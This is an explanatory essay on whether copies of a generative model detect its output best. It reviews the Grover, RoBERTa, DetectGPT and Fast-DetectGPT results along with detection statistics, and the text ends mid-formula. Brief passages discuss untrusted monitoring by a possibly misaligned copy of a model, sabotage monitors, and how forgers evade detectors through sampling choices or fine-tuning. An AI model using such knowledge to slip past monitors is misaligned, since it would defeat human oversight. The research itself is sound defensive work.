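# When the best detector of a model's output is a copy of the model

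## What does it mean for a model to detect its own output?

Self-detection means using a generative AI model, or a copy of it, to examine the model's own output, such as a news article, a picture, a chat reply or a piece of software. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) presented Grover, a language model that writes news articles, and concluded that the best defence against Grover was Grover itself. The Grover-based detector told the model's articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best detectors based on other models.

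Software companies now do something that looks similar. At OpenAI, an automatic reviewer checks every pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code). *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this reviewer and the company's code generator as one underlying model with two tasks. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of AI agents that reviews nearly every pull request there and leaves the approval to humans. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) reports 208,145 pull requests on GitHub, the largest public host of code, that the same AI product both wrote and reviewed.

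It is tempting to read Grover's 92% as support for the code reviewers. It isn't, because the two systems answer different questions.

### Who made it, and is it wrong?

Provenance detection means deciding whether a machine, or one particular model, made an output. Fault detection means deciding whether an output is wrong, unsafe or harmful, whoever made it. The Grover detector does provenance detection, because it labels text as "human" or "machine" rather than as true or false.

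In practice, detecting machine-written text was very different from detecting disinformation. Zellers and colleagues believed that people, not machines, wrote most of the disinformation then online, so even a flawless Grover detector would have missed most of it. It would also have flagged harmless material, since some news sites publish truthful articles that software fills in from templates. Both problems arise because the detectors, as Zellers and colleagues wrote, "primarily leverage distributional features rather than evidence". They use statistical patterns in the text and don't check its claims against the facts.

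A human writer's style sometimes gives away a lie. Researchers have used stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, both to attribute texts to authors and to detect misinformation. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) examines whether the second use extends to machine-generated text, and suggests that the stylistic differences between true and false text may be subtler there. One would expect this, because a language model picks its words by the same procedure whether the resulting sentence is true or false.

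Being good at finding faults doesn't make a model good at identifying authors. A failing test shows that a program is broken, but not who broke it. Similarly, OpenAI's reviewer comments on both human and machine code, and its comments about bugs are useful in both cases.

Detecting provenance and detecting faults can conflict. Suppose a model has learned the wrong year for a treaty. A copy of that model will consider the wrong year just as likely, so a sentence containing it will look typical of the model, which helps a provenance detector but gives a fault detector no reason to flag it. This matters most for untrusted monitoring, the proposal to have a possibly misaligned model, often a copy of the generator, watch the generator's actions. Such a monitor has to detect faults, so results about recognizing authorship don't show that it will work.

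### How a language model scores a text

The *Grover* project page (2019) attributes the result to the generator's familiarity with "its own habits, quirks, and traits". Mechanically, that familiarity consists of the probabilities the generator assigns to text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. In an example from *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the word "President" is followed by "Joe" with probability 0.37, "Biden" with 0.24 and "Donald" with 0.11, according to a GPT model. The remaining 0.28 is divided among all other tokens.

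The software writes by drawing one token at random with those odds, adding it to the text, and repeating. Because a draw from the whole vocabulary will occasionally produce a very unlikely word, developers often exclude the least probable tokens first. Zellers and colleagues mostly used nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold p. With p at 0.7, only the three names above (0.72 together) could follow "President". The Grover team usually set p much higher, and used 0.96 for the articles it showed to human raters.

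To score a text that already exists, the same network reads it from left to right, and the software records the probability of each token that really does come next. Nothing is random here. The probability of the whole text is the product of these numbers, which for a long text is tiny, so researchers add up logarithms instead:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

The result is the text's log-probability. In the example, "Joe" contributes log 0.37, about −0.99, and "Donald" contributes log 0.11, about −2.21. A total closer to zero means a less surprising text. Any language model can score any text, including text it did not write. Two models will give the same text different scores.

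### Three ways to use a copy, and the access each needs

The most direct way is to use the probabilities the model assigns to the text. The detector runs the text through a copy of the generator, computes a statistic from these probabilities, and compares it with a threshold. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) notes that this avoids the need to collect labelled examples but requires the ability to query the generator.

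Another way is to train a classifier on top of the copy. Zellers and colleagues put a special marker at the end of each article and took the network's hidden state at that point, a list of numbers that encodes the preceding text. They fed this list to an added layer that outputs "human" or "machine", and trained the result on 5,000 articles of each sort. This method requires labelled examples and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Classifiers of this type do very well on texts that resemble their training texts, but can do badly on others. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, lists overfitting to particular models among the main weaknesses of these classifiers.

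Another method is to ask the model directly. A user can paste in a text and ask the chat model whether a machine wrote it, or paste in a code change and ask for a correctness score from 1 to 10. This method requires only a chat window and works for both provenance and fault detection, but the answer doesn't necessarily draw on the probabilities inside the model. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), none of 15 chat models scored highest on its own texts.

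So a developer who holds the weights can do all three, while an outsider can often do only the last. Services that report probabilities without releasing weights are becoming less common. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) surveys commercial models up to early 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. GPT-5 returns none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, only in some configurations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned log-probabilities, but Gemini 3.0 Pro does not. Anthropic's Claude has never offered them.

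Even those figures flatter the outsider's position. Some services report probabilities for the text that the model generates but will not score a text that the user supplies, as *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) found, and a detector needs the supplied text. Researchers have three workarounds, all lossy:

- *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* puts a yes-or-no question to the model and reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer. This is a cross between asking and measuring.
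- Bao and colleagues used an older type of service that did score supplied text but showed only a few top alternatives at each position. They filled in the rest of the list with a smoothly falling curve.
- *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) assumes an interface that returns nothing but text. It gives the model the same opening up to 16 times and counts how often the expected token follows. Sixteen draws can't tell a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.0001, but the method needs only a roughly correct ranking over a great many openings (three million in the experiment).

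Researchers classify detection methods as "white-box" or "black-box", but they define the terms differently. Bao and colleagues call a method white-box if it has full access to the model that does the scoring, even when another model wrote the text. *TSM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-written Wikipedia edits, classifies methods by their access to the generator's internals. A small open model that scores GPT-4's prose is therefore a white-box detector under the first definition but not under the second.

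### Degrees of kinship

When the generator is unavailable, the detector has to score the text with a different model, called a surrogate. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* notes that this weakens the signal. How much it weakens presumably depends on how closely the two models are related, and there are four degrees of relatedness to distinguish.

An exact copy has the same weights as the generator, but a close checkpoint, which is a snapshot of the same model from slightly earlier in its training, also counts as a copy here. The Grover generator had trained for 800,000 steps, and Zellers and colleagues started the detector from the snapshot at 700,000 steps because they wanted little overlap between the two sets of weights. They then trained that snapshot further as a classifier. "Grover detects Grover" therefore means that a classifier built from an earlier checkpoint of Grover detects the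 output of the later one.

A same-family model has the same developer as the source and usually shares much of its design and training data, but it differs in size, version or later training, so it is a relative and not a copy. An unrelated model shares none of this by design, though its training data may well include much of the same web text. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) uses three of the four degrees in one set of experiments. When the source is known, the detectors score text with the source model itself, and methods that compare two models add the base model from which the source was tuned. When the source is unknown, most detectors use the same small model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, whichever model wrote the text. Qwen3.5-2B-Base is a relative of one of the five generators in the study and unrelated to the other four.

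Published claims about self-detection sometimes blur these distinctions. Bao and colleagues conclude that the latest models "can effectively detect their own outputs". Yet all the scoring models in their *Glimpse* experiments came from OpenAI, and three of the five generators came from Anthropic and Google. The best scores were 0.98 on ChatGPT's texts and 0.97 on those of Claude 3 Opus, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that a strong model makes a good detector, but it only weakly supports the idea that being related to the generator helped much.

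A shared product name doesn't guarantee a shared model either. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb warn that in their 208,145 same-product reviews, the model that reviewed the code may differ from the one that wrote it, since one product can run on several models. Even when the underlying model is the same, the reviewer may behave differently because it has extra training, other instructions, or a fresh conversation instead of the one where the code was written.

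### Measuring a detector

A positive is an output that the detector should flag, meaning a machine-written one in one task and a faulty one in the other. Accuracy is the share of outputs that the detector labels correctly. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives it flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of positives it misses. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are positive, and recall is the share of positives that are flagged. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

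Unlike measures that depend on where the detector's threshold is set, AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models rated code patches in a fresh conversation with an AUROC of 0.99, so a patch that passed its tests scored higher than one that failed in 99 of 100 random pairs.

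A high score on any of these measures can mislead when machine-written texts are rare. Zellers and colleagues tested Grover on equal numbers of human and machine articles, which is a sensible way to compare detectors but very different from the mix a newspaper or school would see. If a detector errs on 8% of human texts and 8% of machine texts, and 10 of 1,000 texts are machine-written, it will catch about 9 of the 10. It will also flag about 79 of the 990 human texts, so only roughly one flag in ten will be correct.

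| | 500 machine texts in 1,000 | 10 machine texts in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine texts caught | 460 | about 9 |
| Human texts wrongly flagged | 40 | about 79 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Precision | 92% | about 10% |
| F1 | 0.92 | about 0.19 |

Both columns show the same detector, with the same AUROC and accuracy. A detector that called every text human would be 99% accurate in the right-hand column. For even half of the flags in that column to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 8% to a little under 1%.

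The same arithmetic applies to detecting faults as well as authorship, and it shapes how companies set their thresholds. Trębacz and colleagues want a review comment to appear only if its expected benefit is positive: the chance that it is correct times the loss it prevents, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. In the right-hand column above, even if checking took no effort, a flag would be worth showing only if a correct one did between eight and nine times as much good as a false one did harm. OpenAI accordingly let its reviewer miss some bugs to reduce false alarms. The designers of a sabotage monitor might reasonably make the opposite choice, because one miss could do more harm than a great many wasted checks.

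False positives also affect some writers more than others. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* reports that trained classifiers wrongly flag people who write in non-dominant varieties of a language, so an average false-positive rate of 8% could be far higher for some writers. Partly for that reason, the study measures how vocabulary shifted across the whole collection of papers rather than judging individual ones.

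## What did the Grover experiment show?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, and held back the larger versions because people might use them to produce fake news. Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington instead built the kind of generator they were worried about and looked for the best way to detect it.

Grover has the same architecture as GPT-2 but was trained only on news, using 120 gigabytes of articles collected between December 2016 and March 2019 from the 5,000 sites that Google News indexes. It treats an article as five fields (site, date, authors, headline and body) and learns to predict some of them from the others. A propagandist could therefore supply a headline and the name of a newspaper, and Grover would write the article. Its three versions had 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters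 (weights). When the largest one rewrote articles from propaganda sites, the average trustworthiness score that human raters gave them rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3, so it would be unwise to rely on readers to notice machine-written propaganda.

### The test

Zellers and colleagues trained every detector, including Grover's, on 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written news articles, then tested it on 8,000 others. This imitates the situation of a platform that has plenty of human news but only a limited number of an adversary's articles, taken from an account it shut down for posting machine-written news. The articles dated from April 2019, after the generator's training data ended. Each machine-written article combined a real article's headline, date and authors with a body generated by Grover.

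The experiment compared the Grover classifier, built from an earlier checkpoint of the generator, with classifiers based on GPT-2, BERT and FastText. It used the two smaller sizes of GPT-2. BERT, a Google model, is trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. It generates text poorly but is usually a better classifier than models that read only from left to right. The team trained BERT for another 50,000 steps on news before the comparison to adapt it to the subject matter. FastText, a far smaller program, looks only at short sequences of words.

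In the unpaired test, a detector received one article at a time and had to label it as human or machine. In the paired test, it received a human and a machine article with the same headline, date and authors, and had to give the machine article the higher score. The paired test is easier because the detector doesn't need a well-placed threshold. It is also less realistic. Pu, Sarwar and colleagues (2022) chose not to use it in *Deepfake Text Detection* because a real defender wouldn't have the matching human article.

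The team tried six nucleus sampling cut-offs, from 0.9 to 1.0 (no cut-off), for every combination of generator and detector, and reported accuracy at the cut-off that was hardest for that detector on a separate validation set. The table gives unpaired accuracy, then paired accuracy, in percent. Bold marks results where the detector is a copy of the generator.

| Detector | Text by Grover 1.5B | Text by Grover 355M | Text by Grover 124M |
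| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grover 1.5B | **92.0 / 97.4** | 98.5 / 100.0 | 99.8 / 100.0 |
| Grover 355M | 80.8 / 89.0 | **91.2 / 96.9** | 98.4 / 100.0 |
| BERT 340M | 73.1 / 84.1 | 75.9 / 91.5 | 97.5 / 99.9 |
| GPT-2 355M | 70.1 / 78.8 | 78.0 / 87.0 | 90.3 / 96.8 |
| Grover 124M | 70.1 / 77.5 | 80.0 / 88.2 | **89.2 / 95.7** |
| BERT 110M | 67.2 / 80.0 | 76.6 / 89.5 | 84.1 / 96.2 |
| GPT-2 124M | 66.2 / 72.5 | 71.9 / 79.6 | 83.5 / 89.6 |
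| FastText 11M | 63.8 / 65.9 | 65.6 / 69.0 | 69.7 / 74.4 |

### Ninety-two against seventy-three

The famous comparison, Grover's 92.0 against BERT's 73.1 in the first column, is between models of different sizes. That Grover has 1.5 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the BERT model, and the team tested no rival that large. (OpenAI didn't release its GPT-2 of that size until November 2019.) Size clearly matters, since Grover's accuracy on the same articles falls to 80.8 at 355 million parameters and 70.1 at 124 million. Using a Grover of roughly BERT's size removes about 11 points of the 19-point gap, leaving Grover about 8 points ahead of BERT and 11 ahead of GPT-2.

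That comparison has its own problem, because the 355-million-parameter Grover is a smaller version of the 1.5-billion-parameter one, not a copy. The middle column compares a copy with unrelated models of equal size. There, the 355-million Grover classifies text from a generator of its own size and scores 91.2, against 75.9 for BERT and 78.0 for GPT-2. I think this is better evidence for self-detection than the headline result, because size doesn't explain the 13-point lead over GPT-2.

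At the smallest size, Grover's lead over BERT shrinks to five points, 89.2 to 84.1. In the paired test, the small BERT beat the small Grover on all three generators, including the generator that Grover was a copy of.

A larger detector could also do better than a copy of the generator. The 1.5-billion-parameter Grover was the best detector of text from the 355-million-parameter Grover, scoring 98.5 against the copy's 91.2. On text from the 124-million-parameter Grover, the larger BERT scored 97.5 and the larger GPT-2 scored 90.3. Both are unrelated to Grover and about three times the generator's size, and both did better than its copy. The claim that "the best defence against Grover is Grover" holds for an exact copy only at 1.5 billion parameters, and no larger detector was tested at that size.

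Even at equal size, comparing Grover with GPT-2 and BERT doesn't isolate the effect of using a detector related to the generator. GPT-2 shares Grover's architecture but was trained on general web pages, and it predicted news articles much less well. BERT was trained on news but has a different design. The comparison lacks a left-to-right model trained on the same news from a different random start. A NeurIPS reviewer summed up Zellers and colleagues' result as "it takes a thief to catch a thief" and objected that they hadn't tested the idea beyond Grover.

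In their reply, which NeurIPS published, the researchers pointed out that BERT had lost even though it was trained on news, and that Grover was the best detector even when the detector and generator differed in size and so shared no parameters. This supports using a related model but weakens the case that it must be an exact copy. Their paper mentions one similar result from other work, in which a GPT classifier beat the smaller BERT at telling human-written sentence endings from those written by GPT, GPT-2's predecessor.

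### The empty tail

Zellers and colleagues attributed Grover's advantage to how generators choose words. During training, a language model predicts the next word of a text that a human wrote. When it writes, it continues from its own words, which it never did in training. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. One odd word makes the context less like the training text, which makes the next prediction slightly worse, and the errors build up.

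The team measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each position. They had the largest Grover model write articles with no cut-off, then used the same model to score them. Except at the very start, its articles had higher perplexity than human ones, and the gap grew with length.

A cut-off at 0.96 removes most of the odd words and keeps the perplexity down. But it leaves another trace, because human writers do use words from the improbable 4%, known as the tail, and the truncated generator never does. Take a text of 200 words, and treat each word as one token. If each human word has a 96% chance of falling inside the permitted range, the chance that all 200 do is

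0.96²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03%.

A human text of this length would contain eight tail words on average, and a machine text would contain none. This calculation is slightly oversimplified, because the probabilities of the permitted words usually add up to slightly more than the threshold (the three names after "President" added up to 0.72 with a threshold of 0.7), and because the words of a text aren't independent of each other. Still, the evidence grows quickly as the text gets longer.

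To use this evidence, a detector has to identify which words were in the tail at each position, and the generator's probabilities define the tail. A model with different probabilities would put the cutoff in a different place, so it would misclassify some permitted words as forbidden and some forbidden words as permitted. Zellers and colleagues suggested that this is why BERT did worse.

A forger therefore faces a trade-off, because a high cut-off leaves exposure bias visible while a low one removes more of the tail. In the 200-word example, a human text would stay within the top 98% by chance about 1.8% of the time, but within the top 92% only about six times in 100 million. Detection was hardest with cut-offs between roughly 0.92 and 0.98, depending on the detector. The hardest cut-off was considerably lower for the larger BERT than for the Grover of similar size. This fits the explanation,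 because if BERT can't locate the tail, removing more of it helps BERT little, while also removing oddities that BERT could detect.

This evidence is indirect, though, and Zellers and colleagues said only that Grover "might" be the best detector for this reason. The explanation also predicts too high an accuracy. A detector that located the tail exactly would be right almost every time on articles of several hundred words, but the copy was right only 92% of the time. The classifier presumably learned something cruder. It was trained on only 10,000 labelled articles, and it started from an earlier checkpoint, whose tail would differ slightly from the generator's.

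Another difficulty is that Grover also detected news written by GPT-2 with 96% accuracy, although its classifier had never trained on GPT-2's text, according to Zellers's essay *Why We Released Grover* in The Gradient. Grover's probabilities shouldn't locate GPT-2's tail especially well. The 96% isn't strictly comparable with the 92%, because the 92% comes from the hardest cut-off and the GPT-2 samples that OpenAI had published didn't use nucleus sampling. But a detector that does so well on an unrelated model's text must be using something more general than patterns specific to Grover's own output.

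### OpenAI's contrary result

In November 2019 OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 along with its own research on detection. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, built a classifier from RoBERTa, a model that works like BERT but was trained for longer on more data. RoBERTa has a different architecture from GPT-2 and divides text into tokens differently, but the classifier identified text from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy.

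They also reported that RoBERTa was consistently more accurate than a GPT-2 classifier of equal capacity, and called this "in part contrary" to the Grover result. The report gives no figures for the GPT-2 classifiers, so readers can't tell how much more accurate RoBERTa was.

Two later groups tested RoBERTa on Grover's articles. In *Neural Deepfake Detection with Factual Structure of Text*, Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2020) used the original news data with the same 10,000 training articles. Their RoBERTa, with about 124 million parameters, scored 80.7% unpaired and 89.2% paired on text from the largest Grover. These scores are nearly equal to those of the 355-million-parameter Grover detector (80.8% and 89.0%) and more than ten points above those of the Grover detector of RoBERTa's size.

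Pu and colleagues compared RoBERTa with the full 1.5-billion-parameter Grover classifier. Grover was more than ten times larger but scored only slightly higher, with an F1 of 0.871 against RoBERTa's 0.863. RoBERTa was clearly better on news articles from two commercial writing services, scoring 0.921 against Grover's 0.876 on one and 0.874 against 0.769 on the other.

Grover's 0.871 corresponds to an accuracy of about 86%, well below the original 92%. One likely reason is that Pu and colleagues used only the first 512 tokens of each article, while the original test allowed 1,024. The cut-offs differed too, at 0.94 for Grover's test articles and 0.96 for RoBERTa's. So the full-sized copy's lead over a small RoBERTa might be less than one point, as in this comparison, or about 11 points, if we compare the original 92.0 with Zhong and colleagues' 80.7.

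### Why the results differ

The amount of training data may well explain why OpenAI's accuracy was so high. OpenAI published 250,000 generated training examples for each GPT-2 model, fifty times as many as Grover's 5,000. A classifier with few examples depends heavily on what it learned before, which should favour a copy of the generator, but with many examples any capable network can learn the generator's patterns from scratch. Grover's own accuracy rose to 98% with more examples. The amount of data can't fully explain RoBERTa's success, though, because RoBERTa did just as well as a much larger Grover with the original 10,000 articles.

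The two experiments also used different kinds of text. In the Grover experiment, GPT-2 had to classify news, which its training had not prepared it for. OpenAI tested GPT-2 on general web text, the kind of text it was trained on, and it still did worse than RoBERTa. The difference in domain therefore helps explain why GPT-2 did worse than Grover, but not why it did worse than RoBERTa.

The sampling method has a large effect on the percentages. OpenAI trained one RoBERTa classifier on text in which the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 chose each word from its 40 most probable candidates. The classifier was 99.1% accurate on more text of this kind, but 50.2% accurate on text from the same generator without any cut-off, which is about what guessing would achieve. A classifier trained on nucleus-sampled text scored between 94% and 97% on all three kinds of text. OpenAI drew the nucleus cut-off at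 random between 0.8 and 1.0, while Zellers and colleagues reported results for the hardest cut-off, so OpenAI's 95% came from a somewhat easier test than Zellers and colleagues' 92%. This difference affects the detectors' scores more than their ranking.

Zellers and colleagues had proposed that models that read from left to right are best at detecting the traces of generation. But RoBERTa, which reads in both directions like BERT, detected generated text with little trouble. The simplest explanation is that BERT was a weak detector because it was poorly trained, since Pu and colleagues note that RoBERTa's developers had found it significantly undertrained. If so, much of the advantage Grover seemed to have in 2019 from detecting its own output came from being better trained than BERT.

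However, OpenAI's result doesn't show that copies are useless. The larger RoBERTa has 356 million parameters, so a GPT-2 classifier of equal capacity is a smaller version of the 1.5-billion-parameter generator, not a copy of it. None of these experiments compared a full-sized copy with an unrelated model that was equally large and equally well trained, which would settle the question.

### With few examples, and without the weights

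Zellers and colleagues also tested a defender who has far fewer than 5,000 of the adversary's articles. They gave the classifier a small number of articles from the largest Grover, the adversary's model, and in some runs added articles from a smaller Grover to bring the total to 5,000. With 16 to 256 of the adversary's articles and none added, accuracy stayed around 50%. With articles added from the 355-million-parameter Grover, it was around 78%, and it approached 92% as the share of the adversary's articles grew.

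The experiment withheld the adversary's articles but apparently not its weights, since only the 1.5-billion-parameter classifier reached 92%. Starting from a copy therefore gave a trained classifier almost no advantage until it had enough examples to learn from. Text from a weaker related model made up for most of the missing examples.

Zellers and colleagues argued from their results that developers should release their generators, because keeping them private would leave little recourse against people who misused similar ones. The Gradient essay gives three reasons for release: models of that generation could not yet write news of human quality, a serious adversary could train its own Grover for about $35,000, and research on defences requires the weights. The team first shared the largest model with more than 30 research groups that had applied for it, then made it public in September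 2019.

Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release had benefits, but replied that it also "enables misuse itself" and that defences can fail. The *Grover* project page concedes part of this, since a strong detector of this kind is also a strong generator. Publishing the detector's weights therefore also releases most of a text generator. RoBERTa has this drawback to a lesser degree, though publishing a RoBERTa detector still lets forgers practise evading it.

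The developers of today's leading models keep the weights private. The first two reasons for release no longer apply to these models, which write fluent news and cost far more than $35,000 each to train. The concern about defence has partly come true, because outside defenders can't get a copy of a closed model to examine the text that a propagandist can generate with an ordinary subscription.

But having a copy of the generator now seems less necessary for defenders than it did in 2019. Training a RoBERTa classifier requires samples of the generator's text but not its weights. OpenAI released such samples in May 2019, when it published outputs from all four sizes of GPT-2 while still withholding the two largest models. A developer that wants to help outside detectors could do the same now, or run the detector itself and offer the results as a service.

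Publishing the weights also lets an adversary alter them. An extremism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and the Grover detector then missed most of the resulting text. It still labelled nearly all human text correctly, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred could give a platform reason to suspect a whole network of accounts. A defender using a copy of an open model as a detector would have the same problem, because the copy would no longer match the model the adversary had retrained.

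## Why do a model's own probabilities give its text away?

Unlike the Grover classifier, which needed thousands of labelled articles before it worked well, a detector that uses only the generator's probabilities needs none. Statistical theory gives good reason to expect such a detector to work, and also shows what a copy of the generator can't provide.

### The best possible test

Suppose a detector has to decide whether a text x came from one particular generator or from a human. The generator produces x with probability p(x), and a human writer does with probability h(x). The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) shows that flagging x when the likelihood ratio p(x)/h(x) exceeds a threshold catches the most machine texts of any test with the same false-positive rate. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) applies the lemma to text detection.

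To see why the lemma holds, suppose the detector may flag at most 1% of human writing. Flagging a text x uses up h(x) of that 1% and catches p(x) of the machine's output. The detector therefore catches the most machine output by flagging the texts with the highest ratio p(x)/h(x) first and stopping when it reaches the limit.

In logarithms, the ratio becomes log p(x) − log h(x). A copy of the generator supplies the first term exactly if it has the same prompt and sampling settings. It doesn't supply the second, and leaving that out causes errors in both directions. With invented numbers, a stock legal disclaimer might have a log-probability of −40 under the generator, which is very high for its length. People also write it word for word, so log h(x) might be −35, and the ratio favours a human author. A paragraph about an obscure beetle might score −300 under the generator and −330 under human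 writing. The difference of 30 very strongly favours the generator, even though the paragraph is very improbable under both.

Nobody has a formula for h(x), and it presumably differs between a chemist and a poet. If the generator is also unknown, both terms are unknown. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) addresses this case and describes machine-generated text as coming from a mixture of many models.

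Researchers have found ways to do without a formula. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) compares the text with two reference samples, one human and one machine. It proves that the resulting score is a log-likelihood ratio under a simplified model of language in which each step depends only on the one before. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) tests only whether model A wrote the text. The test assumes that A did not write it and requires no information about who else might have. This suits someone who suspects a particular model and can run a copy of it.

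### Longer texts and better models

Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, worked out how quickly the best test improves as the text gets longer. Fix the false-positive rate and let n be the number of tokens. The share of machine texts that the test misses then falls roughly as

exp(−n × D(h‖p)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(h‖p) measures how badly the generator predicts human text. It is the average, over tokens that humans write, of each token's log-probability under human writing minus its log-probability under the generator. It is zero only if the two distributions match exactly.

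For a small example, sort all words into "common" and "rare", and suppose that 4% of the words humans write are rare but only 2% of the generator's are. Then

D = 0.04 × log(0.04/0.02) + 0.96 × log(0.96/0.98) ≈ 0.0079.

If a better generator uses rare words 3% of the time, D falls to about 0.0016. This halves the gap in word use but cuts the divergence by a factor of five, so the detector needs a text five times as long for the same error rate.

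| Rare words in the generator's text | exp(−nD) at 200 tokens | exp(−nD) at 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.0004 |
| 3% | 0.73 | 0.21 |

The formula leaves out factors that change more slowly with length, so these numbers show how fast the error shrinks, not the actual error rates. If a generator never used rare words (the empty tail from the Grover experiment), D would be infinite, because a single rare word would prove that a human wrote the text.

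Developers train a language model by reducing its cross-entropy on human text, which equals D plus a constant, the unpredictability of human language itself. Improving the model this way therefore shrinks D, the quantity that makes its text detectable. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so Varshney and colleagues conclude that text from models with lower perplexity is harder to distinguish from human text.

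The calculation treats tokens as independent, which makes detection look easier than it is. It also assumes that the detector has access to both distributions and that the model is meant to imitate human writing. Developers train chat models further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, which can move their output away from the way people write. A newer chat model is therefore not necessarily harder to detect than an older one.

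### DetectGPT

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, proposed a substitute for the missing human term. Their detector compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself, in these steps:

1. Blank out random two-word spans until about 15% of the words are gone, and have T5, a model that fills in gaps, write replacements. Repeat this to get about 100 rewrites.
2. Compute the log-probability of the original and of every rewrite under the suspected generator.
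3. Subtract the average for the rewrites from the score of the original, and flag the text if the difference is large.

As a formula, with k rewrites x̃₁ to x̃ₖ,

d = log p(x) − (1/k) × [log p(x̃₁) + … + log p(x̃ₖ)].

Mitchell and colleagues also divided d by the standard deviation of the rewrites' scores, which typically raised AUROC by about 0.02. The table shows the calculation with invented numbers and only four rewrites.

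| | Machine text | Human text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| log p of the original | −210 | −205 |
| log p of the rewrites | −228, −221, −233, −226 | −203, −211, −204, −206 |
| Average of the rewrites | −227 | −206 |
| d | 17 | 1 |
| d divided by the standard deviation | 3.4 | 0.3 |

The human text here has the higher log-probability because its subject is simple, so a detector that used log p(x) alone would wrongly rank it as more likely to be the model's. The rewrites correct for this. They share the original's subject and much of its vocabulary, so their average score is roughly what a text like this normally gets, and it can be seen as a rough stand-in for log h(x).

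Mitchell and colleagues describe the method in terms of curvature. Think of log-probability as the height of a landscape in which every point is a text. If a text lies on a peak, every small step leads downhill. For an ordinary function f of one variable, the height of a point above the average of its two neighbours at distance s is

f(x) − ½ × [f(x + s) + f(x − s)] ≈ −½ × s² × f″(x),

which is positive where the curve bends downwards. DetectGPT's d estimates the same thing averaged over many directions. Texts don't vary continuously, so the argument imagines small steps in meaning, and it works only if the rewrites are still sensible sentences. Experiments support this: larger versions of T5 gave better detection, while filling the gaps with random tokens worked badly.

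A model's text should lie on a peak because the model assigns higher probability to some phrasings than to others that a person would consider equally good. A rewrite by T5 tends to replace those phrasings with less probable ones. Mitchell and colleagues compare this to an unintentional watermark.

In the main test of DetectGPT, five generators continued the first 30 tokens of human texts in three genres, and the detectors used each generator's own probabilities. DetectGPT had a higher AUROC than the best earlier method that needs no training in 14 of the 15 combinations of generator and genre. The largest improvement was on news written by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, where DetectGPT reached 0.95 and the best earlier method 0.81. On GPT-NeoX's imitations of Wikipedia, the figures were 0.79 and 0.76. The one exception was GPT-NeoX's stories, where DetectGPT reached 0.93 and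 the best earlier method 0.95.

### Does it have to be the same model?

Mitchell and colleagues took three models, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, and had each score text from all three. Detection was best when the generator scored its own text. When a different model did the scoring, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were better on average than GPT-J, the largest of the three.

In a similar comparison in *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), DetectGPT averaged 0.955 across five generators when each scored its own text, but 0.874 when GPT-Neo scored everything. On GPT-J's text, the figure fell from 0.94 to 0.86, even though GPT-J and GPT-Neo come from the same developer and were trained on the same text. This is cleaner evidence for the value of an exact copy than the Grover experiment, because the detector needed no training and only the scoring model changed.

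### One pass instead of a hundred rewrites

DetectGPT is slow because the scoring model has to read every rewrite from the beginning. Fast-DetectGPT avoids this by leaving the text as it is and considering alternatives one token at a time. At each position, the scoring model has already produced a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The detector can therefore calculate the log-probability that a random draw from those probabilities would have on average, and compare it with that of the token in the text. Summed over all positions, and with one model doing all the work, the score is

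d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ,

where μ is the expected total for random draws and σ is its standard deviation.

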